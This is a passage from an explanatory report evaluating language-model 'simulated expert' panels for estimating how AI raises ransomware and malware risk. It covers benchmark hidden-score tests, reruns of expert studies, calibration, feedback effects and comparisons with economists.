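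The human panel's heavier tails came mainly from its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attempts. These estimates spread further apart as the tasks got harder, but the experts' probability estimates didn't. A probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how far experts can disagree, but the number of attempts has no such limit. The heavier tails therefore don't prove that the human panel judged its uncertainty correctly. The machine panel's failure to become less certain is still a warning sign, because there is clearly less evidence about attackers with a far more capable AI than about attackers without one.

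The width of the ranges also affects the expected damage. For quantities, SaferAI fits a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

The lowest and highest values here are the ends of the fitted distribution, which depend partly on the expert's plausible range. Suppose the baseline damage per attack has a best guess of $200,000 and a distribution from $50,000 to $3 million, with an average of about $642,000. For attackers with AI, a simulated expert raises the best guess to $220,000 but gives estimates that produce a distribution from $100,000 to $400,000, with an average of $230,000. The best guess rises by 10% while the expected damage falls by 64%, only because the distribution no longer includes attacks that cause more than $400,000 in damage.

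Murray and colleagues believe that this effect distorted some of their other risk models. The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine models, but expected damage fell in the two covering state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had seen the baseline ranges but often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ones.

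The simulated experts also wrote that current AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down, which Murray and colleagues consider a second cause of the fall. This seems a weak reason to expect less espionage, since a capable intelligence service can stop using a tool that hinders it. The simulated experts acknowledged that such attackers could limit the problem, but they still lowered several estimates slightly, and these reductions compounded.

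The same narrowing may have contributed to the simulated experts' lower total for ransomware against small firms. That difference could be seen because human experts had also made estimates for that risk model. No human panel made estimates for the two risk models in which risk fell below the baseline. One cybersecurity specialist checked all the simulated experts' uplift values for implausible estimates, but the published results still include those falls.

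## Machine panels tested where the answer is known

Nobody can tell whether the human or the simulated experts came closer to the truth about ransomware, because nobody has observed it. Lorenz and Fritz therefore gave machine panels related questions with known answers, such as what share of a benchmark's tasks a particular AI system solves. They published *Scalable Delphi* in February 2026 and later revised it with more data and language models. The work isn't fully independent of SaferAI's, because Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, and he and Lorenz adapted their five personas from it.

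### Conditions that any reliable estimator must meet

An estimator may fail on questions with known answers even if nobody can confirm whether it is right about attackers. Lorenz and Fritz set two conditions, calibration and sensitivity. For calibration, estimates should rise and fall with the known true values, and the stated ranges should contain those values about as often as their confidence levels imply. For sensitivity, relevant information should improve the estimates, and removing it should move them back towards an uninformed guess.

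According to the February version, failing either condition disqualifies a panel. Lorenz and Fritz present the conditions as necessary, not sufficient, so a panel that meets both may still give wrong estimates outside the tests.

### Predicting a hidden score

In the main test, Lorenz and Fritz hide one score and ask the panel to estimate it from the others. For Cybench, they use a list of 20 agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them run commands. For example, when they hide Claude Opus 4.6's score of 93%, the panel reads about the benchmark and sees the names and scores of the other 19 agents, with short descriptions of most of them. They repeat this for every agent.

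They do the same with 23 agents on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an AI has to write code that triggers known flaws. It covers 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. BountyBench gives ten agents three scores each, for detecting, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. The panel has to estimate one of these 30 scores and can see the same agent's other two.

Five simulated experts answer each question once, without a feedback round, and the panel's estimate is the average of their answers. Lorenz and Fritz ran the test with two leading commercial models of 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They also used GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, three open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

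### How close the estimates came

One measure of success is correlation, which is 1 when estimates rise in a perfectly straight line with the true scores and 0 when there is no linear relationship. In the revised paper, the correlations for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 range from 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 in the first version. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the panels got better, because correlations tend to be higher when the scores are more spread out. The revision expanded the Cybench list from 16 agents to 20, and the longer list includes two that scored 82% and 93%, far above the rest.

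Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors. A panel that put every agent exactly 30 points too high would have a perfect correlation. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses in either direction, includes such errors. On Cybench it was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. Using the average of the other 19 agents as the guess for each agent would give an error of 20 points.

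The revised paper also gives Brier scores, a standard measure of squared error for probabilities, for all five models. If an agent's true success rate is q, then

Brier score = q(1 − q) + (estimate − q)²

The first part is the same for every panel, so subtracting it leaves the squared miss. The table shows the resulting root-mean-square errors in percentage points. These are somewhat larger than mean absolute errors because squaring gives large misses more weight.

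| Language model | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Average of the other agents | 17 | 26 | 20 |

For BountyBench, the last row uses the other agents' average on the same type of task. All five models beat the simple averages, and two of the open-weight models did about as well as the commercial ones. Llama 4 Maverick was much worse on Cybench.

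The February version also compares correlations, but that comparison is unfair to the simple average, which predicts a hidden agent's score as the average of the others. On the revised Cybench list, for example, that average is 25% when the best agent is hidden and 29% when the worst is hidden. The prediction is therefore lowest for the best agent and highest for the worst, which produces a correlation of exactly −1, so beating that correlation doesn't show that a language model predicts well.

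Lorenz and Fritz also calculate the expected calibration error. They sort the estimates into ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), compare the average estimate in each band with the share of tasks the agents solved, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. On CyberGym the error was 2.1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model. This is small, but chance doesn't explain it, since a perfectly calibrated panel would rarely exceed 0.6. On the other two benchmarks, every model's error was within the range expected by chance.

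That second result is weak evidence of calibration. Each score there rests on only 40 tasks, so chance alone could produce an error of about four or five points. Misses within a band can also cancel out. If the panel predicts 25% for two agents that score 15% and 35%, the band shows no error. Even Llama 4 Maverick passed this check on Cybench, though its predictions there were typically off by 17 points.

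### How much the other scores give away

Simple averages are easy to beat because the lists contain near-duplicates. Four of the CyberGym agents run GPT-4.1 with different software, and all scored between 7.2% and 9.4%. Predicting any one of these scores from the average of the other three would give an error of less than two points. Eight of the 23 agents share a language model with at least one other, and predicting their scores from agents with the same model gives an average error of about 2.5 points. On BountyBench, the three dedicated coding tools patched 87.5% to 90% of the vulnerabilities, while the other seven agents patched 25% to 60%.

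Some of the Cybench descriptions also hint at the answer by indicating roughly how the agent compares with others. Software generated the descriptions from developers' documents and publications about the agents. The entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro mentions its "lower success", and the one for Llama 3.1 405B puts it behind the leading closed models at solving this kind of task.

Statistical methods can use these patterns and require no knowledge of cybersecurity. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the scores of 84 language models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models on benchmarks the models had in common. When they hid half of each model's scores, their method predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. They had removed near-duplicates because these would make prediction "trivially easy".

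The two error figures aren't directly comparable. A median doesn't reflect the size of the worst misses, the benchmarks are different, and the statistical method needs some of the target model's own scores, which the Cybench panel didn't have. But the result suggests that the statistical method would be a better baseline for the panel than an average, at least for BountyBench, where the panel is given two of the agent's three scores.

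Prediction is much harder when no other scores are visible. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 descriptions of benchmarks, without their names, and asked how GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored. GPT-5 was off by about 15 points on average, while always guessing the overall average would have been off by 21 to 23. Seven doctoral students in the field tried a sample of the questions and were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. The descriptions help somewhat, but much of the accuracy in the hidden-score test probably comes from the neighbouring scores.

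### Withholding the names and descriptions

To test sensitivity, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the predictions with less information. In one version the panel saw only numbers, with agents and benchmark made anonymous. In two others they restored either the benchmark's description or the agents' names and descriptions, and in the last they restored both. These are the correlations in the February version:

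| Benchmark | Numbers only | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | around zero or negative | above 0.85 |
| CyberGym | about 0.5 to 0.7 | above 0.94 |
| BountyBench | about 0.82 | above 0.92 |

Information about the agents mattered more than information about the benchmark. The panels were therefore using what they read, as the second condition requires.

The low starting point on Cybench is less impressive than it looks, because no estimator could have done well there. The February list had 16 agents, and a panel given 15 anonymous numbers has nothing to distinguish the hidden agent from the others. On BountyBench, the numbers alone show that agents rarely detect vulnerabilities and often patch them. Using each task type's average as the estimate gives a correlation of 0.79, close to the anonymous panel's 0.82.

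The fairly high starting point on CyberGym is odd, since its scores also form a single column, but the order of the list may explain it. In the revised paper, the CyberGym list is sorted from highest score to lowest, while the Cybench list is mostly alphabetical. If the February panels were given the agents in similar orders, the hidden agent's place in the CyberGym list would have revealed its approximate score. Rerunning the panels with the agents in random order would settle this.

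Lorenz and Fritz also compare one simulated expert's reasoning with and without the model names. From the numbers alone, it filled a gap in the sequence and put the agent at 32.5%. Told that the agent was GPT-4o, it reasoned that the model was weaker than Claude Opus 4 but clearly stronger than o3-mini, and estimated about 30%. Lorenz and Fritz call both estimates reasonable. But GPT-4o scored 12.5%, well below o3-mini's 22.5%, so the better-informed estimate was still 17.5 points too high. This is one expert on one question, and the panels were usually much closer, but it shows that a sensible-sounding rationale is poor evidence that an estimate is right.

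A harder test of sensitivity would add irrelevant or misleading details and check that the estimates do not change. It would also be useful to check whether estimates on the risk questions themselves move in the right direction. SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, and a panel could do the same even if it predicted benchmark scores well.

### Did the models remember the answers?

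BountyBench and CyberGym came out in May and June 2025, after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. An early version of Cybench appeared in August 2024, so both models' training data could include its first results.

Lorenz and Fritz checked this in two ways. First, they asked each model to state the agents' Cybench scores without seeing any other scores or descriptions. The average error rose from 4.5 to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.1's memory was thus barely better than the simple average, which misses by 20 points. But the agents included some whose results came out too late for either model to have learned them, so the models may still have remembered some of the older scores despite the large overall error.

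The second check addresses this problem by keeping only the agents whose results appeared after each model's training data ended. That left 11 agents for GPT-5.1 and eight for Claude Opus 4.1. The errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points, but the differences were within statistical uncertainty. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of these two models' accuracy. This conclusion doesn't extend to GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which came out after all three benchmarks.

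### Ranges that miss the answer

The best guesses were good, but the plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, when they should rarely miss it. On a strict reading, they fail the part of the first condition that requires ranges to contain the truth as often as stated. After discussion, the human groups in the reef study by Hemming and colleagues came within three percentage points of their 80% target.

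Other tests have found the same overconfidence. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven language models about health, personality and labour statistics. Ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but telling a model to reason for longer did not consistently help. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used questions that call for rough numerical estimates and found that the models' 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time. They suggest that the models behave as if the extreme parts of their own distribution didn't exist. If so, this could explain why SaferAI's simulated experts gave such narrow ranges for damage.

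Both teams corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to measure how far the truth tends to lie from the best guess. For example, if a model's ranges are typically 10 points wide and the truth lies within 15 points of the best guess in 95% of the known cases, the corrected range for a new question would extend 1.5 times the original width on each side of the best guess. A 10-point range would become 30 points wide.

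Widening a panel's ranges to account for its past misses works only if the new questions resemble the old ones. Researchers could do this for benchmark scores, but they have no known answers about ransomware gangs to check the panel's estimates against. They could use the correction from benchmark scores instead, but it would probably be too small, because a panel estimating what a gang can achieve has no true values from similar cases to guide it.

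### From benchmark scores to attackers

The panels' good best guesses of benchmark scores are only limited evidence that they can estimate risk, because risk estimates have no neighbouring values to draw on. A panel predicting the score of Claude Opus 4.6 can see that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82% of the tasks, but a panel estimating how often a gang gets administrator rights with a new AI has no such figures for other gangs using other AIs. It has to decide what a solved puzzle means for a real attack.

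In SaferAI's pilot, human expert panels A and B were 34 points apart on how much an AI that solves Frog WAF would help criminals. They could have disagreed this much even if both had predicted every Cybench score perfectly. Similarly, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had almost the same errors on benchmark scores, but in Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransomware study, their estimates of the number of gangs differed more than sixfold at the hardest task.

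Every answer in the hidden-score test is a percentage, so the test doesn't cover quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attempts. The human and simulated experts in SaferAI's study disagreed most about those quantities. The test also leaves out police, ransom negotiations and the other human obstacles that the experts in that study argued about. Each expert in the test answered only once, so the results don't show whether feedback makes a panel more accurate or just more uniform.

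Most of the hidden scores also lie between scores given to the panel, whereas estimating the damage at saturation means extrapolating beyond anything observed. Researchers could imitate this by hiding the scores of all the newest agents at once. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did something similar with their statistical method, predicting the scores of 27 newly released models from older models' data and five of each new model's own scores. The median error was still only 4.8 points, but this test also covers only the prediction of benchmark scores, not of damage.

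The test can still expose serious faults. A panel would have done badly if it had ranked AI systems wrongly, ignored what it was told about them or consistently overrated them. Llama 4 Maverick's large errors on Cybench show that a poor result is possible, and the test also revealed the narrow ranges. Failure may not always be disqualifying, though. A malware specialist who has never followed AI benchmarks might predict their scores badly and still know a lot about how gangs work.

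A closer test would compare estimates with the known outcomes of attacks. SaferAI acknowledges in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that it hasn't yet checked its risk models against real incidents, though it plans to. Lorenz and Fritz suggest comparing estimates with incidents over several years, or with the results of staged attacks under controlled conditions. A staged attack would at least provide a true success rate for breaking into a defended network, but the hired testers, unlike real attackers, don't risk arrest or have to collect a ransom.

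## Machine panels rerun on published expert studies

Benchmark scores have known answers, but they don't show how a panel handles questions about attackers. Lorenz and Fritz therefore also gave machine panels the questions that human experts had answered in three published studies: SaferAI's malware pilot, its ransomware model and a study of future sea-level rise. Nobody knows the true values in these studies, so the reruns can only show where machines and people agree and, sometimes, why they disagree.

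Lorenz and Fritz ran separate panels with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In each panel, one model played five experts, who each gave an estimate and a written reason. A mediator, also a language model, then summarised the estimates and main arguments without naming anyone or recommending a value, and the simulated experts confirmed or revised their answers.

Rerunning the malware pilot with the GPT-5.1 panel took five minutes and cost $1.69. Rerunning the ransomware model took about eleven minutes with either language model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

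### The malware pilot

The simulated experts estimated a criminal group's chance of success for the same five Cybench tasks as the human experts in the pilot. Like the humans, they started from a 25% baseline and could look back at their earlier answers. Murray and colleagues published the pilot in March 2025, after both models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized the human answers.

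GPT-5.1's final estimates differed from human panel A's by 5.0 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8 points and were generally higher. The two human panels were 16.6 points apart. Lorenz and Fritz point out that GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to a human panel than the two panels were to each other.

This result is weaker than it sounds because it is the closest match among four possible comparisons between two models and two human panels. GPT-5.1 was much further from panel B. Panel A's averages were above panel B's on every task, and GPT-5.1 was well above both on Unbreakable. The published figures therefore imply that GPT-5.1 was at least 16 points from panel B on average, which is about the same as the gap between the two panels. If Claude Opus 4.1 was above panel A on every task, it was about 29 points from panel B.

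GPT-5.1's estimates were therefore close to those of panel A, one side in a disagreement between experts. Panel A treated a solved task as a sign of broad ability, and any third panel, human or machine, that shared this view would probably have produced similar numbers. Neither the pilot nor the rerun shows that panel A was right.

The 16.6-point gap is also an easy standard to meet, since a rule that ignores the tasks' content comes within 8.9 points of either human panel. GPT-5.1 came closer than that to panel A, but Claude Opus 4.1 was further away.

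On at least three of the five tasks, some machine estimates fall outside the range of human judgments, although Lorenz and Fritz write in the February version of their paper that the estimates fall within it across tasks. The highest final human answer for It Has Begun was 30%, while one machine panel averaged about 34%. On Frog WAF, the highest human answer was 75% and one machine panel averaged about 82%.

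The clearest exception is Unbreakable, where the machine panels averaged 51% and 61% and the human panels averaged 39% and 30%. No human expert's final answer was above 45%. This task accounts for at least 12 of the 25 points that separate GPT-5.1 from panel A across all five tasks. The human experts suspected that the task's solve time overstated its difficulty, and Lorenz and Fritz suggest that this may explain the models' higher estimates. Deleting the solve time from the task description and rerunning the panel would test this for less than two dollars.

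The order of the tasks may have influenced both the human and the simulated experts. Some participants in the pilot felt drawn to raise their answer each time, and a simulated expert that can see its last estimate may do the same. Lorenz and Fritz kept the earlier answers visible to match the human conditions, but they note that a language model, unlike a person, can answer each question without any record of the previous ones. Comparing the two set-ups would show how much of the rise in estimates comes from answering in sequence.

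### Attack volumes nineteen times apart

For the ransomware model, the machine panels worked from the sheets that SaferAI had given its nine human experts. Their estimates of probabilities agreed well with the human ones, as those of SaferAI's own simulated experts had. The number of attackers and the number of attempts were another matter. These are the median final answers for an AI that can solve the hardest task, with the product of the two medians in the last row:

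| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| **Attempts per year, all attackers** | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

Multiplying the median answers to the two questions gives attack volumes about 19 times apart for the two language models. This is only a rough estimate, because it ignores how each expert's two answers are related. For example, an expert who expects many new gangs might expect fewer attempts from each.

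SaferAI's method for estimating its baseline gives a rough check on these numbers. Murray and colleagues started from about 700 affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger operator, and assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of around ten people. They then counted only the gangs that attack firms of the right size, steal and encrypt data, and get in through a flaw in a public application. That left about ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

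The human and GPT-5.1 medians for the most capable AI are both still within that range. Claude Opus 4.1's estimate of 175 gangs is close to the total number of such gangs that SaferAI assumed to exist. Some human experts expected existing gangs to switch to this kind of attack, so 175 isn't impossible, but almost all existing gangs would have to switch unless many new ones formed. Claude Opus 4.1's estimate of 900 attempts a year is about 17 a week for a gang of ten. In one of its baseline calculations, SaferAI put the practical limit without AI at about three a week.

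### The direction of the gap depends on the model

SaferAI's simulated experts, played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, had often given lower estimates of quantities than the human experts. GPT-5.1's medians fit this pattern: they were 10% below the human median for attackers and 22% below it for attempts. But Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were almost six times as high as the human experts' for attackers and more than twice as high for attempts. Raising all machine estimates to correct for excessive caution would move Claude Opus 4.1's even further from the human panel's.

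SaferAI used a different prompt and only one round, so the contrast between the two Claude models may not come entirely from the models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, however, went through the same procedure, and the gap between them was there from the start. These are the average answers in the first round:

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers, easiest task | 12 | 17 | 22 |
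| Attackers, hardest task | 27 | 176 | 52 |
| Attempts, easiest task | 218 | 220 | 354 |
| Attempts, hardest task | 312 | 970 | 524 |

Both models gave lower risk estimates than the human experts at the easiest task. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates then rose much more steeply as the tasks got harder, and ended far above the experts'. A model can therefore give low risk estimates for today's AI systems but the highest estimates for future ones, and a check at a single capability level would miss this.

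How cautious GPT-5.1 looks also depends on which human figure it is compared with. Its estimate of 27 attackers is about half of the human experts' first-round average of 52 but close to their final median of 30. Some of the gap between the two human figures may come from revisions between the rounds, but a few very high answers would also produce it.

Each panel received only its own answers as feedback, so the feedback couldn't move the two models toward agreement. Putting both models on one panel might have narrowed the gap, but it wouldn't have shown which estimate was closer to the truth. Even with separate panels, reporting both results would show users that the number of attackers could be 27 or 175.

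### A ransom read in two ways

Part of the disagreement about quantities came from an ambiguous question rather than from different views about ransomware. One risk factor is the size of the ransom, and the sheet said that victims who pay lose $550,000 on average and that 30% of victims pay. SaferAI wanted an estimate of what the first figure would be with AI, because its risk model already has a separate factor for whether the victim pays. But the question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. An expert could reasonably include victims who pay nothing, which would make the starting point 0.3 × $550,000, or $165,000.

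That reading counts the payment rate twice. Suppose a gang encrypts the files of 100 firms, and 30 of them pay $550,000 each, for a total of $16.5 million. If an expert enters the average across all 100 firms, $165,000, as the ransom, the model multiplies it by the same 30% and gives a total of only $4.95 million.

Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000. The human experts all used the intended figure. Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to make clear that it concerned the ransom when the victim pays, and ran the first round again. The table gives the median first-round answers in thousands of dollars:

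| Panel | Urgent | Primary Knowledge | Partial Tenacity | Shuffled AES | Randsubware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, original wording | 180 | 190 | 205 | 210 | 220 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original wording | 175 | 220 | 320 | 450 | 575 |
| GPT-5.1, reworded | 575 | 600 | 625 | 650 | 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reworded | 575 | 600 | 680 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Human experts | 550 | 550 | 578 | 632 | 750 |

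The new wording removed the error. Every simulated expert's answer for the easiest task, Urgent, was now within 6% of $550,000. On the hardest task, Randsubware, GPT-5.1 went from 71% below the human median to 7% below it.

With the original wording, Claude Opus 4.1 more than tripled a starting figure that was far too low, which brought its estimate for Randsubware fairly close to the human median, at 23% below. With the correct starting figure, its estimate was a third above the human median, and two of its simulated experts estimated ransoms of $1.4 million. The misreading had partly hidden the model's tendency to predict steep increases from more capable AI, which also appears in its estimates of the number of attackers.

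SaferAI's largest reported gap may have a similar cause. Its simulated experts fell at most 70% below the human ones on any quantity, and starting from $165,000 instead of $550,000 makes an estimate exactly 70% too low. The match could be a coincidence, especially since SaferAI used another model and a longer prompt, but it is a good reason to check how the simulated experts understood the ransom question before concluding that they were cautious.

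### Feedback removed the right answer

A second round should help with this kind of mistake, as discussion probably did for the expert in the malware pilot whose estimate fell from 75% to 30%.

In the Claude Opus 4.1 panel, feedback had the opposite effect. For the easiest task, one simulated expert started from the intended $550,000 and answered $575,000, while the other four gave between $170,000 and $180,000. The mediator reported the lowest, average and highest estimates and noted that one expert was notably higher than the rest. The expert with the high estimate concluded that it was an outlier and "should moderate downward", and cut its estimate to $275,000, which fits neither reading of the question but is close to the panel's average of $254,000.

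GPT-5.1's panel also had one dissenter, which kept its answer. It wrote, correctly, that the others had probably confused the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. But it gave this explanation in the second and final round, so the other four never received it.

The dissenter in both panels was the same persona, a specialist in defending networks. SaferAI's original description makes this persona conservative about what attackers can do, yet it gave the highest ransom estimate both times, so its outlook doesn't explain the answer. If one persona dissented at random in each panel, it would be the same one in both panels one time in five, so the match may well be chance.

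The mediator's summary reported the numbers accurately but didn't show that the experts were estimating different things. Asking each simulated expert to describe what its number referred to, before any of them saw the others' estimates, would probably have exposed the problem. A human organiser could also have noticed that the answers fell into two groups, one near $165,000 and one near $550,000, with nothing in between.

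### Personas made little difference

To test the personas, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists in the malware rerun with five identical "superforecasters", described as good at careful probability estimates and with no particular security background. The panel estimates changed by an average of 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1, and the changes went in different directions.

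Changing the language model mattered more. GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from human panel A and Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8, so the two models must have been at least 7.8 points apart. Their estimates of the number of attackers differed by a factor of more than six. On these questions, a panel of two language models would have covered a wider range of opinion than a panel of five specialists.

Lorenz and Fritz conclude that how well the panels perform depends mainly on the Delphi structure rather than the knowledge attached to each persona. The persona test can't show this, because both versions of the panel used the same structure. The language model itself could be responsible instead. Separating the two explanations would require comparing panels with and without feedback on questions with known answers.

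Feedback clearly makes the simulated experts agree. In the revised paper, the differences between personas fell from 2.4 percentage points before feedback to 0.5 after it. Across both rounds, GPT-5.1 referred to the panel's average or the feedback in 46% of its written reasons, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 50%. The first round had no feedback to refer to, so nearly every second-round answer must have mentioned it. The human experts did so in 0.6% of their reasons, but they had talked to each other in a workshop and had less need to write it down.

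Lorenz and Fritz use the spread of the five answers to measure the panel's disagreement. If that spread shrinks by about four fifths between rounds without new evidence, the second-round spread is a poor measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The first-round spread is a better measure, though it also leaves out everything the five personas have in common.

### What the written reasons leave out

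Every estimate comes with a reason, which should let a reviewer trace the number. For the ransom question, this worked with only one of the models. GPT-5.1's written reasons included the calculation that led to $165,000. Claude Opus 4.1 referred to "modest increases" and slightly better identification of valuable data but gave no calculation in its written reasons. Its starting figure appeared only in the longer reasoning it produced before answering, so a reviewer who read just the final explanations would have found nothing wrong.

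Lorenz and Fritz also had a newer language model, GPT-5.5, label 1,862 written reasons from the human and machine ransomware panels according to the kinds of argument they contained. The table shows how often four of these kinds appeared:

| Argument | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a technical limit | 25% | 80% | 62% |
| Names a non-technical limit | 14% | 42% | 34% |
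| Judges whether the benchmark task is relevant | 17% | 47% | 17% |
| Expresses substantial uncertainty | 66% | 95% | 31% |

The simulated experts mentioned limits on attackers far more often than the human experts did, yet Claude Opus 4.1 still gave much higher estimates for the number of attackers and attempts. Part of the difference in the table may arise simply because a language model will write out a full set of considerations for each of 50 estimates, which a busy specialist won't do.

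Labeling the arguments experts make explains very little of the variation in their estimates, since two experts can make the same points and give very different numbers. The panel and the question together account for 27.1% of the variation in relative uplift, and adding labels for eleven kinds of argument raises this to 28.9%.

The number of attackers is the clearest example. At the hardest task, every final-round reason from both machine panels named a non-technical limit, such as police action, a saturated market or how many affiliates the ransomware operators can take on. GPT-5.1 described the AI as something like a nearly senior assistant for exploiting flaws, and in the first round it multiplied the baseline by 2.7. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote of the "democratisation of technical aspects" and multiplied it by about 18. The labels show that both mentioned a limit, but not how high each put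 it.

The two models give similar arguments for their estimates of 27 and 175, so a reviewer can't tell from the arguments which number is better. Asking for the ceiling as a number would help. A panel could estimate how many affiliates the ransomware operators would accept, how many gangs would then have the necessary skill, and how many of those would choose small firms. The two models' answers might still be far apart, but a specialist in criminal markets could then say which of these component estimates looked wrong.

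### Sea level and newer data

The third rerun used a 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues, in which experts estimated how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea levels under low and high warming. The study's results came out years before the models' training data ended, so agreement with the human experts would be weaker evidence here than in the SaferAI studies. The rerun is more useful as a test of updating, because Lorenz and Fritz ran the GPT-5.1 panel a second time with measurements of the ice sheets from after 2018. The new figures put the ice sheets' contributions 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres above the earlier trend, with margins of error larger than the differences. The panel's median estimates nevertheless fell by about 20%. For the year 2300 under high warming, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres and the 95th percentile fell by 13%. Random variation between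 runs probably doesn't explain all of this, because increasing the panel from five simulated experts to 14 had barely changed its estimates. A downward revision makes sense if the panel had expected ice loss to have sped up by now, but this one is large for a few years of data that hardly depart from the trend. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the revision is right. They present the rerun as a demonstration that a panel can take in new observations within minutes, whereas the original experts would have to be brought together again. One way to test whether the panel updates sensibly would be to give it invented measurements that show a clear acceleration and check that its estimates rise.

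## Whether models repeat experts' biases: evidence from economics and forecasting

Language models learned from text that experts wrote, so a machine panel may agree with a human one because it has copied the experts' errors. "Bias" can mean three different things here, and each takes different data to show:

- A model may err in the same direction as human experts. To show this, researchers need human answers, machine answers and the truth for the same questions.
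- A model may make errors that people don't make. This takes either the truth or an experiment in which an irrelevant detail changes the model's answer, plus human answers for comparison.
- Models may give answers that are too alike. Human and machine answers are enough to compare the spread, but only the truth can show that the narrower spread is too narrow.

Agreement between a model and experts doesn't show whether they share a bias. Suppose experts put a probability at 60% and a model puts it at 58%. Both are far off if the true probability is 40%, and both are close if it's 59%. A single shared error is also weak evidence of a shared bias, which would show up only over many questions. For example, forecasters who expected normal growth in 2020 all erred in the same direction because they didn't foresee the pandemic, and they need not have copied one another.

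The ransomware estimates have no true values to check against, but economics and forecasting offer much larger human records, some of which include outcomes.

### Fifteen models and 179 economists

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared the answers of 15 language models from five developers with 45,983 answers from 179 leading academic economists. The economists responded to 885 propositions between 2011 and 2026, on subjects such as trade, taxes and financial regulation. Each model was prompted to act as an expert economist, answered every proposition once, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The table shows the answers in percent. The middle column leaves out abstentions, which the models' prompt didn't allow.

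| Answer | Economists | Economists who gave a view | 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1 | 16.0 | 0.1 |
| Agree | 33.3 | 40.6 | 59.9 |
| Uncertain | 21.0 | 25.6 | 12.5 |
| Disagree | 11.6 | 14.1 | 24.8 |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| No opinion | 17.9 | – | – |

The models almost never chose "strongly agree", and most of the few cases came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gürdal and Torul think the most likely cause is training that rewards neutral answers. But the models chose "strongly disagree" nearly as often as the economists did, so a general reluctance to give extreme answers can't be the whole explanation.

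The models' written reasons sounded more definite than their votes. Gürdal and Torul compared each reason with five sample justifications, one for each answer, and the reasons leaned towards "strongly agree" 22.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the votes because a model wrote the samples and the economists' figure comes from their votes rather than their reasons.

The economists picked their group's most common answer 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models picked it more often. This doesn't mean that the models know more economics, because the study has no independent record of which propositions are true. If most of the economists were wrong about a tariff, a model that repeated their view would count as accurate.

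Models matched the majority less often when the economists disagreed. Gürdal and Torul take this as a sign that the models depend on a clear consensus in their training texts. A simpler explanation is that a narrow majority is harder to match, even for the economists themselves. Questions published after a model's training data ended provide a more direct test of copying. On those questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale, while Claude 3 Haiku's showed no clear change. Both models are old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

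All 15 models were also less likely to agree with economists who reported more confidence. Agreement fell by an average of 1.85 percentage points for each extra point of confidence. Very confident economists often held minority views, so a panel of simulated experts would tend to leave out confident dissenters. This matters more when estimating expected damage than when taking a vote, because a few high estimates can dominate an average.

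The models' average reported confidence was 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Gürdal and Torul call several models severely miscalibrated because their confidence was far higher than their rate of agreement with the majority. That criterion is questionable because an economist can be confident in a view while knowing that most colleagues reject it.

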